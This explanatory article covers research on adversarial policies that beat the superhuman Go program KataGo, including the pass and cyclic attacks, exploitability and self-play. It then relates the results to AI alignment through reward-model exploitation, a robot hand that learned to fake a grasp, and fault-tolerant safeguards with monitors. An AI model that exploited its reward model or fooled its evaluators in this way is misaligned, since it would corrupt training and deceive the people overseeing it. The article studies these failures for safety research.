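# Superhuman game AIs as a testbed for AI safety and robustness research

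## Go programs, self-play and worst-case performance

Superhuman game AIs are programs that play a game such as chess, Go or poker better than any human. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have used them to study whether AI systems in general become hard to make fail as they become very good at a task on average. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this by training opponents solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These opponents won nearly all their games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs. Understanding this result requires some knowledge of Go, how such programs choose their moves, and game theory.

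### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe. The attacker would have to fill both points to capture it, but a stone placed on either one would have no liberties and would capture nothing.

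A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores a point for each of its stones on the board and for each empty point that only its stones border. White usually gets a few extra points, the komi, for moving second. In *The game of Go*, John Tromp and Bill Taylor fit all of this into ten short rules, including one that forbids recreating an earlier position.

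Human players usually stop when the outcome is clear, agree which of the remaining stones are dead (the opponent could capture them if play went on), and remove them before counting. Computer rules don't rely on such an agreement. The version that Wang and colleagues used removes stones only from territory that its owner would keep even by passing every turn, and counts everything else as it stands. So a program that passes too early can lose a game that two humans would agree it had won.

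### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu based KataGo on the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a single neural network that takes a board position and produces several outputs, two of which matter for play. The policy head gives each legal move a probability of being good. The value head estimates the chance that the player to move will win.

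A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each round starts at the current position and walks down the tree, and at every step it takes the move *c* with the highest score:

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N_total / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value estimate over all positions searched below that move, P(c) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(c) is the number of earlier walks through it, and N_total is the number of walks through all the alternatives combined. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high policy probability but few walks. When a walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds the position, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages. After the search, it generally plays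 the move that received the most walks. The number of positions examined this way before each move is called the number of visits, and it is the usual measure of how much a Go program searches.

The bonus term means the search may never try a move with a low policy probability. After 100 walks, an untried move with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 5.5, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets 0.011. Wu found a similar problem in training. Random noise sometimes led the search to try a good but unexpected move, but a poor first evaluation stopped it from exploring the move further, so its strength stayed undiscovered. To address this, he forced a minimum number of walks through any such move once the search had tried it.

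More visits make KataGo much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. With no search at all, the network they attacked came out at about 2,740, the level of a weak professional. Above 128 visits it was superhuman, and at 512 it stood around 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. (These figures rest on a chain of comparisons between programs, and on the assumption that ratings carry over along the chain.)

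The program generates its training data through self-play, by playing games against itself. The policy head learns to match the moves that the search preferred, and the value head learns to predict the winner. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training data. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) point out in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that self-play also provides an opponent at the program's own level, so the difficulty rises automatically as the program improves. Wu's main KataGo run took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games, using about a fiftieth of the computation behind Facebook's comparable program, ELF OpenGo. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had been trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats KataGo as the closest practical precedent for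 self-play training with limited resources.

### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Worst-case performance is how badly a system does when someone looks for its weaknesses, while average-case performance is how well it does in ordinary use. For most AI systems, worst-case performance is only vaguely defined because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. It has a precise definition in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

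Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set it out as follows. A policy is a rule for choosing moves. Write v(π, σ) for the expected result of policy π against an opponent's policy σ. The best response to π is the σ that makes this number as low as possible. The minimax value of the game, v\*, is the most that any policy can guarantee itself against its own best response. Then

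exploitability(π) = v\* − min over σ of v(π, σ)

or, in words, how far below the guaranteed result a perfect opponent can push you. (Where the two seats differ, as Black and White do, the measure averages over both.) A perfect policy scores zero.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much worst-case performance can differ from average performance. Count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so that the minimax value is 0. Suppose an agent always plays rock, and that of its ten regular opponents, eight always play scissors, one always plays rock and one always plays paper. The agent wins eight matches, ties one and loses one, for an average of 0.7. Its exploitability is still 1, the maximum, because an opponent who works out its strategy can play paper every time. An agent that picks at random with equal odds averages 0 against the same ten opponents, and its exploitability is also 0. The always-rock agent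 would therefore rank higher in a league of these opponents, even though no opponent can beat the random agent in the long run. The 0.7 also depends partly on the choice of opponents. If paper players replaced the scissors players, the always-rock agent's average would fall to −0.9, while its exploitability would remain 1.

Real programs show the same gap between average and worst-case performance, in milder form. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, pitted 43 programs, most of them old tournament entries, against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. One entry, PhasenBott, finished on average 232 points ahead of its opponents, yet one rival beat it by about 112. The tournament winner Greenberg averaged 288 and lost to its worst opponent in the pool by fewer than 4.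 A high average therefore doesn't show whether a program's worst case is strong or weak. Even Greenberg's small loss is only a lower bound on its true worst case, because an opponent outside the pool might beat it by more. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program separately, the average worst loss rose from 316 points to 420.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, because the calculation has to cover the whole game tree. This is barely feasible for a simple form of poker with some 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. Researchers can instead train an opponent against a fixed program and measure how often it wins. Its win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent would do at least as well.

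An exact exploitability figure would not be very informative. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess player with a single losing line and a player who always resigns have the same exploitability, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest asking how hard the winning strategy is to learn. This matters for Go because no program can play it perfectly. Every program must therefore have some losing line, and the open question is how much work it takes to find one.

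### What self-play promises

Self-play should arguably make a program's weaknesses very hard to find. The program trains against a copy of itself that gains by exploiting any weakness, and the resulting losses push the program to fix it. Wang and colleagues accept a modest version of this argument, in which self-play has already found the exploits that are easy to discover.

A stronger version, fictitious play, dates from 1951 and comes with a proof. Each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. If a game of rock-paper-scissors starts with rock, the best reply is paper until paper makes up two thirds of the record, when scissors becomes equally good and soon better. The best reply never stops changing, but the running averages approach one third for each move. In any two-player zero-sum game, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair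 of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone, and an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) extends the guarantee to games with many moves and adds a second, sampled version that machine learning can approximate.

KataGo's training does not meet the conditions of the proof. The proof requires best responses, or close approximations that keep improving, and in Go exact best responses are as infeasible to compute as exploitability itself. It also requires the whole history of play, but KataGo learned from a moving window of recent games, which held about 22 million positions at the end of a run that generated 241 million. A new network replaced the old one if it won at least 100 of 200 games against it. Passing this test shows that the newest network can match the previous one,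 but not that it beats all the earlier ones, let alone opponents of a kind that never came up in training.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call the missing assumption transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In a transitive game, each player has a single rating and every local improvement is also a global one. Without transitivity, a learner that always trains to beat its latest self can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without improving overall. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, so the issue for a given game is how large the cyclic part is.

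*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) provides some evidence that the missing history matters in practice. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, the learner approached an equilibrium when it kept a sample of its entire past behavior, but diverged when it kept only a sliding window of recent behavior. The finding does not transfer directly to Go, because poker players hide their cards, which makes self-play less stable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as Go. But this result again applies to an idealized procedure, whereas a real network learns only from the positions that its own games reach and has to extrapolate to the rest.

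### The first adversarial policies

The experiments began with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used agents that another team had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The agents competed in a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues froze each agent (the victim) and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the adversary only for winning. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

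In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value, so that it could not see the blocker's movements.

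| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner does worse when it cannot see a normal blocker, as expected, but becomes nearly unbeatable when it cannot see the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning by influencing the runner through what it saw, and had learned almost nothing about blocking. Unusual behavior alone does not explain these wins, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. A strategy like the adversary's, which wins by making one particular victim blunder, is called an adversarial policy.

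The attack's success varied. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim toppled over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack did poorly against four-legged robots, whose bodies give an attacker fewer joint positions to manipulate.

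Further training helped the runner only against the adversary it trained against, whose win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the first originally had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

Gleave and colleagues considered it important that these victims were state of the art and that self-play was supposed to have made them robust. But even state-of-the-art agents in simulated sumo were not very good. In the penalty shootout, the kicker failed to score as often as 30% to 50% of the time against goalkeepers that moved at random or did nothing. Wang and colleagues later described the victims in this line of work as subhuman, and added that in such environments a small disturbance to the victim's movements is often enough to beat it.

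There are two possible explanations for the 86%. Networks trained by self-play may keep weaknesses that a search can find with little compute, however skilled they become. Or these agents may have only partly learned to stay on their feet, and a better wrestler would have pushed the kneeling robot out of the ring. The robot experiments fit both explanations equally well. Deciding between them required a victim that was already better at its game than any human.

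## Why researchers chose a system they expected to be hard to beat

KataGo was far better than any human, so an attack on it could distinguish between the two explanations that the robot experiments had left open. Wang and colleagues also picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They argued that if an attack that needs few resources works even on the system with the best chance of resisting, a wide range of other systems are probably vulnerable too.

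KataGo was also a practical choice because its code and networks are public, so anyone can run it as often as they like. Nobody had released open copies of the strongest programs for StarCraft or Stratego. One member of the team, Michael Dennis, had already constructed a board position that caused KataGo trouble, and this position prompted the project. That makes their expectation that it would be hard to beat slightly less impressive, although misjudging one artificial position is a much less serious failure than losing whole games.

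### Why KataGo should have resisted

Many researchers had expected adversarial weaknesses to disappear once AI systems became capable enough. The standard evidence of such weaknesses came from image classifiers. Researchers had known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture. But classifiers match human vision only on some tests, so an optimist could argue that a classifier with fully human-level vision would not make these mistakes. The same argument could be made about the language models of 2023, which were still worse than people at many tasks. KataGo plays Go far better than the best humans, which ruled out this argument for at least that one narrow skill.

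In 2023, nobody yet had a system that was both superhuman and very general to test. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research agenda of the nonprofit FAR AI, addressed this gap. It cited 2022 work in which Ziegler and colleagues could still fool a language model that had been trained extensively against attacks. That model was general but well below human ability, while the other evidence came from a superhuman system that was narrow.

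Go is also adversarial by nature. A classifier normally learns from pictures that nobody chose to fool it, whereas KataGo faced an opponent trying to win in every training game. Average-case performance should therefore be a better guide to worst-case performance in Go than it is elsewhere. In support of this, Wang and colleagues also cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that rock-paper-scissors cycles in real games become rarer as players get stronger, so few should remain at KataGo's level.

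FAR AI wrote that robustness to adversaries is the key design objective in a zero-sum game. This is probably the weakest of the reasons, because KataGo trained against a copy of itself. A year later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024), by FAR AI's own researchers, noted that nobody had designed these Go programs with robustness in mind. That seems closer to the truth. KataGo's developer wanted a program that wins games, and if he considered robustness, he expected it to follow from that.

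KataGo searches before every move, while most research on robustness had looked at networks that give an answer in a single pass. Search can reveal that a promising move leads to disaster, and with unlimited time it would find perfect play, whatever the network's faults. Wang and colleagues compare search to methods that let a language model consider several alternatives or criticize its own draft before it answers. In practice, search falls far short of perfect play because the network steers it. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. That is about a hundred times as much search as ELF OpenGo used in tournament games against professionals.

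Tseng and colleagues add that an attacker in Go has very few options. The board has 361 points, so a player has at most 362 choices per turn, counting the pass. By comparison, an attacker can alter every pixel of an image classifier's input or type anything into a language model. Lan and colleagues had made KataGo play badly, at fewer than 50 visits, by adding two stones to the board. Wang and colleagues objected that this input was unrealistic, since the move history then implied that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves could also simply make it resign. Wang and colleagues limited their own adversaries to placing stones or passing, which still allows an enormous number of different sequences over a game of several hundred moves.

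The last reason concerns the apparent trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy in image classifiers. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues showed how this trade-off can arise in a simplified problem. Some features of the input predict the right label well on average but are easy for an attacker to change, so a classifier that relies on them gains accuracy and loses robustness. FAR AI's agenda gives the example of DensePure, a leading 2022 defense with mathematical guarantees. DensePure correctly labeled 84% of ordinary photographs in the ImageNet collection, a level an undefended model had reached in 2018, while the best undefended model reached 91%. DensePure's guaranteed accuracy under attack fell to 55% for changes that people could not see.

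In Go, judging a strange position correctly never requires misjudging a normal one, because every position has a correct result under perfect play. A network of limited size may still have to divide its capacity between the two. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of ordinary strength when they trained their own hardened versions, and they note that KataGo's developer was less willing to do so. This tradeoff comes from limited training time and network size rather than from the game itself.

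Amateurs and professionals had also been using KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. But those players mostly used KataGo to improve at normal Go, so their failure to find a bizarre way to beat it is weak evidence that they couldn't have found one.

### How much one broken program proves

A small calculation shows how the argument works and where it could fail. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Let H be the hypothesis that capability alone brings robustness, and give it a prior probability of 0.5. Suppose that if H is true, researchers would find a cheap exploit in a program like KataGo with probability 0.1, and that if H is false, they would find one with probability 0.8. Once they have found one, Bayes' rule gives

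P(H | exploit) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

So one successful attack takes the hypothesis from even odds to about one in nine. Nearly all of the force comes from the 0.1, the claim that an exploit would be surprising if capability made systems robust. The five reasons above are reasons to believe this number is small. With other assumptions the same attack proves much less:

| Assumption about the victim | Chance of a cheap exploit if H is true | Chance if H is false | Probability of H afterwards |
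|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, and likely to resist | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Strong, but fragile for reasons of its own | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Weak, like the simulated robots | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

The bottom row shows why the robot experiments could not settle whether H is true. H does not cover weak systems, so an exploit in one is equally likely if H is true or false, and finding one leaves the probability of H unchanged.

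The middle row shows the serious problem for the hard-case argument. If Go programs have a peculiar fault, unrelated to how capable systems behave in general, then an exploit is not very surprising even if H is true, and H still has a probability of 0.38. Such a fault would also make an exploit more likely if H is false, but raising that likelihood from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the probability of H only to 0.34. Someone who gives even odds to Go programs having such a fault would use 0.3 instead of 0.1 and get a probability of 0.27 for H.

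The argument for choosing Go therefore depends on the premise that Go programs are at least as robust as other systems of similar ability. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they recommend attacking strong systems in other games to find out.

Some of the evidence that makes the attack look more general also weakens this premise. In their 2023 account of the Go attack, Gleave and colleagues note that a DeepMind team found a different exploit against a different program, a copy of AlphaZero, and they take this as strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. The second exploit rules out a bug in KataGo alone, but a fault in the AlphaZero approach is the kind of special fragility that would raise the 0.1. Scientific American later framed the question as whether the result was a one-off or pointed to a fundamental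 weakness in KataGo and, by extension, in other seemingly superhuman AI systems. The weakness could also be shared by programs trained in the same way and by few others.

After a different type of network turned out to have the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and settle on a rule for judging groups of stones that works in nearly all its games but fails badly in the rest. If they are right, self-play is partly responsible for the failure, even though it was supposed to make Go programs hard to beat. Whether the result applies to other systems would then depend partly on how much they rely on self-play, and language models learn largely from human-written text.

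A failed attack would also have been hard to interpret. With the original numbers, it would have raised the probability of H to about 0.82, but KataGo could have resisted because of its search or the small number of legal moves, with capability contributing little. Choosing a hard case makes a success more informative and a failure less so, which was a reasonable risk for a team that already had a suspicious board position.

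### The helper models behind the question

Researchers ask about capable systems because of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. According to FAR AI's agenda, most proposed alignment methods use other models, called helpers, to train or check a main system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The main model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to some kind of bad output, training pushes the main model toward producing it.

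This resembles the Go experiments, with the reward model in KataGo's position and the main model in the adversary's, since the main model gains whenever the reward model makes a certain kind of mistake. The main model doesn't need to be clever or hostile, because the training process searches for those mistakes. In FAR AI's Go experiments, an adversary that started from random moves won decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% once the team had closed the first loophole.

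The problem is more serious for some methods than for others. FAR AI rated five families of proposals by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit its helper, though it calls the ratings subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to check alone | Medium | High | High |
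| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that test or inspect the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The two high-risk methods both train the main system directly on the helper's verdicts. Imitation rewards the system only for matching the examples, so it has little to gain from fooling anyone, but this also limits it to roughly human performance. An auditing tool gives no training signal as long as developers use it only once, at the end. In practice, they would be reluctant to discard an expensive model over one failed check, so they would adjust the training and test again. Each repetition is another chance to produce a model with a problem the tool misses.

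Iterated distillation and amplification resembles the way KataGo learns. In amplification, a model that imitates people answers hard questions by asking copies of itself easier ones. In distillation, a new model learns to give the resulting answers directly. KataGo's search corresponds to amplification, and its training on self-play games corresponds to distillation. Search helped with the weakness in KataGo's network, but even very large amounts did not remove it, so amplification may not fully repair a model's faults.

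KataGo differs from a helper such as a reward model in one important way. The adversary trained against a frozen KataGo, while developers can keep updating a reward model with new human ratings as the main model changes. The reward model then only has to be right about the outputs the main model currently produces. FAR AI accepts that this helps but doubts that it is enough. The main model may find an exploit faster than people can correct it, and reward models updated in this way still gave high scores to gibberish. Human raters can also be fooled, as when a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. The disagreement is about how many human corrections a reward model needs before it stops making a whole class of mistakes, which the experiments with a frozen KataGo could not measure.

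### Odds and proposals in 2023

FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never would. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The standard for "solved" was low, requiring only that attackers could not, in practice, exploit AI systems to catastrophic effect. Smaller losses would be acceptable. For example, an AI would still meet the standard if people could always trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade.

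FAR AI based the 20% on the chance of a sudden insight or of steady progress alongside capabilities. It also took seriously the possibility that present systems only imitate intelligence, in which case transformative AI is decades away and may be robust when it arrives. The 45% reflects the extra money and automated research that would go into the problem once economies depended on AI. FAR AI compared this to cryptography, where code breakers kept up with code makers for decades before the makers pulled ahead. Attackers broke the 1970s US encryption standard in 1999, but no one had broken its 2001 successor when FAR AI wrote. The case for "never" is that better machine learning helps attackers as much as defenders. FAR AI added that people can still lose everything to a cult, even though they evolved among others trying to manipulate them.

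For alignment, "after" is almost as bad as "never", because in both cases the helpers are still exploitable while developers train the first transformative system. Together, the two cases have an 80% probability. These are one group's judgments and aren't based on a model, but they explain why the group gave so much attention to a board game.

One of the agenda's three proposed lines of work was to look for scaling laws for robustness, formulas that use a system's size and training to predict how hard it is to attack. Scaling laws for capability already existed. The gap between average-case and worst-case performance will widen if robustness grows more slowly than capability as systems get bigger, persist if they grow at the same rate, and close if robustness grows faster. This shifts the focus from a yes-or-no question about KataGo to how robustness changes with scale, which FAR AI later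 studied in language models.

FAR AI also wanted to see attacks on other games, which Wang and colleagues also recommend as a check on the weak premise. It suggested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained in the AlphaZero style, and expected it to be harder to exploit than KataGo, because in chess even search with handwritten rules is enough to beat any human. Attacking programs trained by other methods, such as DeepNash for Stratego, would show whether self-play caused the vulnerability.

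Its preferred proposal was fault-tolerant alignment, which assumes that helpers will remain exploitable and tries to limit the damage. Developers could keep the main system from querying any helper that isn't needed for training. They could also use several helpers that work in different ways, so that an exploit for one is less likely to fool them all. A more unusual idea is to rewind training. Developers train the main system for a while, collect human corrections, update the reward model, then return the main system to its earlier state and train it again. The reward model then only has to avoid being fooled twice by the same exploit, and a large difference between the two runs is a sign that the main system found an exploit in the first.

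### What the authors think now

The group at first became more pessimistic about Go. After three defenses failed, Tseng and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the balance seemed to favor attackers. They argued that if strongly superhuman programs can't be made robust in a closed game, robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. This applies the hard-case argument to defenses, and it depends on the same premise about Go.

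Gleave has since changed his mind about part of the problem. In a September 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, he was cautiously optimistic about combining several layers of protection but said that AI systems were still pretty hard to secure. In July 2026, FAR AI published a comparison of the safeguards on leading language models, announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Gleave discussed it that summer in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* and recalled that he had spent much of his career arguing that attackers have the advantage. He now thinks defenders have it "with the right technologies", at least when the goal is to stop language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns.

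Gleave explains that getting harmful help from a model differs from the classic attack on a classifier, where one wrong label is enough. The model has to interpret the request correctly and keep complying for thousands of tokens, while separate monitors check its reasoning and its answers. KataGo had no such monitors. Gleave's new view therefore does not contradict the Go results, which concern a single system without separate safeguards. If anything, it supports the 2023 idea of relying on several independent safeguards when no single one is robust.

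It is also narrower than the question FAR AI asked in 2023. Gleave still expects a determined expert with a few weeks to get past the best safeguards, and he is less hopeful about requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses. He was talking about outsiders, whose accounts a company can ban and whose tricks it can block once it notices them. A main model in training faces neither obstacle, and it has far more chances to exploit its reward model than any outsider has to attack a deployed system.

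## How games make wins, playing strength and attack cost measurable

Go also suited the researchers because they could measure most of what they wanted to know. Software decides who won, ratings put players on a common scale, and anyone can add up the computing time each side used. These measurements all rest on assumptions, and the first attack on KataGo called one of them into question.

### Counting wins

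Two Go programs can play thousands of games without human supervision. White's komi of 6.5 points rules out ties, so every game is a win or a loss, and no person has to judge whether an attack worked. Researchers can then calculate the win rate and its margin of error.

Wang and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson interval, which works directly from the binomial distribution, the chances of getting *k* heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Against KataGo with ten million visits per move, their adversary won 36 of 50 games. The lower end of the interval, L, is the true win rate at which 36 or more wins would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end, U, is the rate at which 36 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

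Σ (k = 36 to 50) C(50, k) × L^k × (1 − L)^(50 − k) = 0.025

Σ (k = 0 to 36) C(50, k) × U^k × (1 − U)^(50 − k) = 0.025

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* games the adversary wins. Solving the equations gives L ≈ 0.575 and U ≈ 0.838, so the true win rate could plausibly lie between about 58% and 84%. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games, and the same calculation gives an interval of 94.3% to 96.9%, which is a tenth as wide. Playing 21 times as many games narrows the interval by a factor of about 4.6, the square root of 21. The rest of the narrowing comes from the win rate being close to 100%, where results vary less.

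The team played so few games at ten million visits because KataGo then needs over an hour per move. Automatic scoring saves the cost of judging games but not of playing them, so the estimates are vaguest for the strongest victims. (Even 58% is still a majority of games, so this hardly matters for the main finding.)

The interval also accounts only for luck. It can't show whether the software counts the right thing as a win, which Go players disputed about the first attack.

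### The pass attack

The first successful adversary beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. The adversary takes one corner, lets KataGo have the rest of the board, places a few stones in KataGo's area and then passes. KataGo appears to be far ahead, so it passes too, and the game ends.

Gleave and colleagues describe how one such game was scored, with the adversary as Black and KataGo as White. The stray black stones could survive if White stopped defending, so the software leaves them on the board. The empty points in White's area then touch stones of both colors and count for neither player. The empty points in Black's corner touch only black stones, so the whole corner counts for Black, and Black wins. Two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead, and White would have won easily.

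This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues examined another 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% every time. It predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. A neural network could evaluate these positions accurately, since the adversary's own network predicted the final scores to within about two points. The team guesses that very few positions like these had come up in KataGo's self-play.

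Much cruder opponents also did surprisingly well. A hand-written program that played random moves near the edge won 45% of its games as White against KataGo playing without search, mostly because of komi. An older KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, also playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose its legal moves at random.

A little search was enough to stop the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games. A version that simulated KataGo's search within its own, which took much more compute, still won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and neither version worked at 32. KataGo with 8 visits plays roughly like one of the world's top 500 humans, so the pass attack never beat a superhuman opponent. In January 2023, Wang and colleagues still used the paper's earlier title, which called the programs "Professional-Level"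 rather than superhuman.

### The dispute over the rules

Many Go players were unimpressed. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one of them wrote that he could just as well invent a rule that five stones in a row win, and then beat KataGo under it. Others thought that KataGo had trained under different rules, in which case it lost because it was playing a different game well.

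That second complaint was mostly wrong. KataGo trained under rules that varied from game to game, and its network received the current rules as input. According to Wang and colleagues, the version they used was the most common, although Wu put its share at a few percent of the training data, growing to perhaps 10% or 20%. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents. KataGo's training rules differ from the plain computer rules by removing enemy stones from territory that is safe even if its owner always passes. But KataGo's territory in these games was not safe in that sense, so both versions score the games the same way. At least one critic in the discussion withdrew the objection after checking this. KataGo also stops passing as soon as it searches a few moves ahead, which shows that it had the right rules.

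A better objection survived. One commenter argued that KataGo may have seen too few such positions in training to learn from them, even though the rules were the same. The network's job is to suggest moves, and search is there to catch its mistakes. Training the network to avoid this trap would use up capacity that it needs for normal play, or make it annoyingly slow to pass against people. According to the same discussion, Wu was untroubled by the attack for similar reasons, and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped it. (Wang and colleagues report that he did confirm the vulnerability.)

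The network makes a real and very large error under rules it was trained on, which is what the researchers were looking for. But the error is weak evidence of how KataGo performs in normal use, where it nearly always searches. Gleave and colleagues add that KataGo has no information about how humans play Go, so it is largely luck that the attack fails under human rules.

The team then patched KataGo so that it passes only when it has no legal moves left outside its own safe territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched version. The upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for the adversary's win rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/1600), or about 0.23%, so the patch clearly works against this opponent. Wang and colleagues call the patched program about as strong as the original, which it beat in 456 of 1,000 games played without search. The interval for that win rate runs from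 42% to 49%, so the patch probably weakened KataGo slightly.

The patch also created a new vulnerability. Go has standoffs, known as seki, where whoever moves first loses stones, so neither player should move there. In one example, KataGo was winning by 8.5 points and only had to pass. The patched version was not allowed to pass, played into the standoff and lost by 25.5 points. The researchers found this because one of their adversaries kept setting up such positions. That adversary lost to unpatched KataGo.

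The team then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and that adversary learned the cyclic attack, which captures a large group of KataGo's stones. KataGo would lose these games under any scoring rules, and the complaint about technicalities mostly ended.

Automatic scoring caused trouble again in later work. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against a newer KataGo and capped training games at 900 moves, when the software scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games to the limit with ko fights, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. The team worried that it would learn to stall in positions that scored as wins at the cutoff but would become losses if play continued. Counting these games as losses cut the share of games that reached the limit from 59% to 22%. The share fell to zero only when the researchers penalized stalling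 more than the heaviest possible defeat. Wins in Go are easy to count once the rules are fixed, but an opponent trained only to win will exploit any difference between those rules and what the experimenter intended.

### Ratings and the superhuman threshold

Winning against KataGo would mean little if KataGo were weak, so the experiments also need a measure of strength. Elo ratings provide one. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

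P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. The difficulty is getting programs and humans onto the same scale, since top professionals rarely play long matches against Go programs.

Wang and colleagues linked the two through ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. They assumed that it would beat the best living player at least 90% of the time. That player was rated 3,845, so ELF OpenGo would be rated at least 4,245, and its final version was about 150 points stronger. An early KataGo network was about as strong as that final version when both used the same amount of search. The network they attacked, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against this early network at 1,600 visits. After adjusting for the extra search ELF OpenGo had used against the professionals, they estimated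 that the attacked network was rated 2,738 without search, and they derived the threshold of 128 visits from that rating.

The first link is the weakest. The researchers note that winning 20 out of 20 games is also consistent with a true win rate of 83%. That would be a lead of about 280 points instead of 400, and all the later ratings would drop by about 120 points. KataGo with 512 visits would still be far above any human, at nearly 4,400, but the threshold would move to more than 128 visits.

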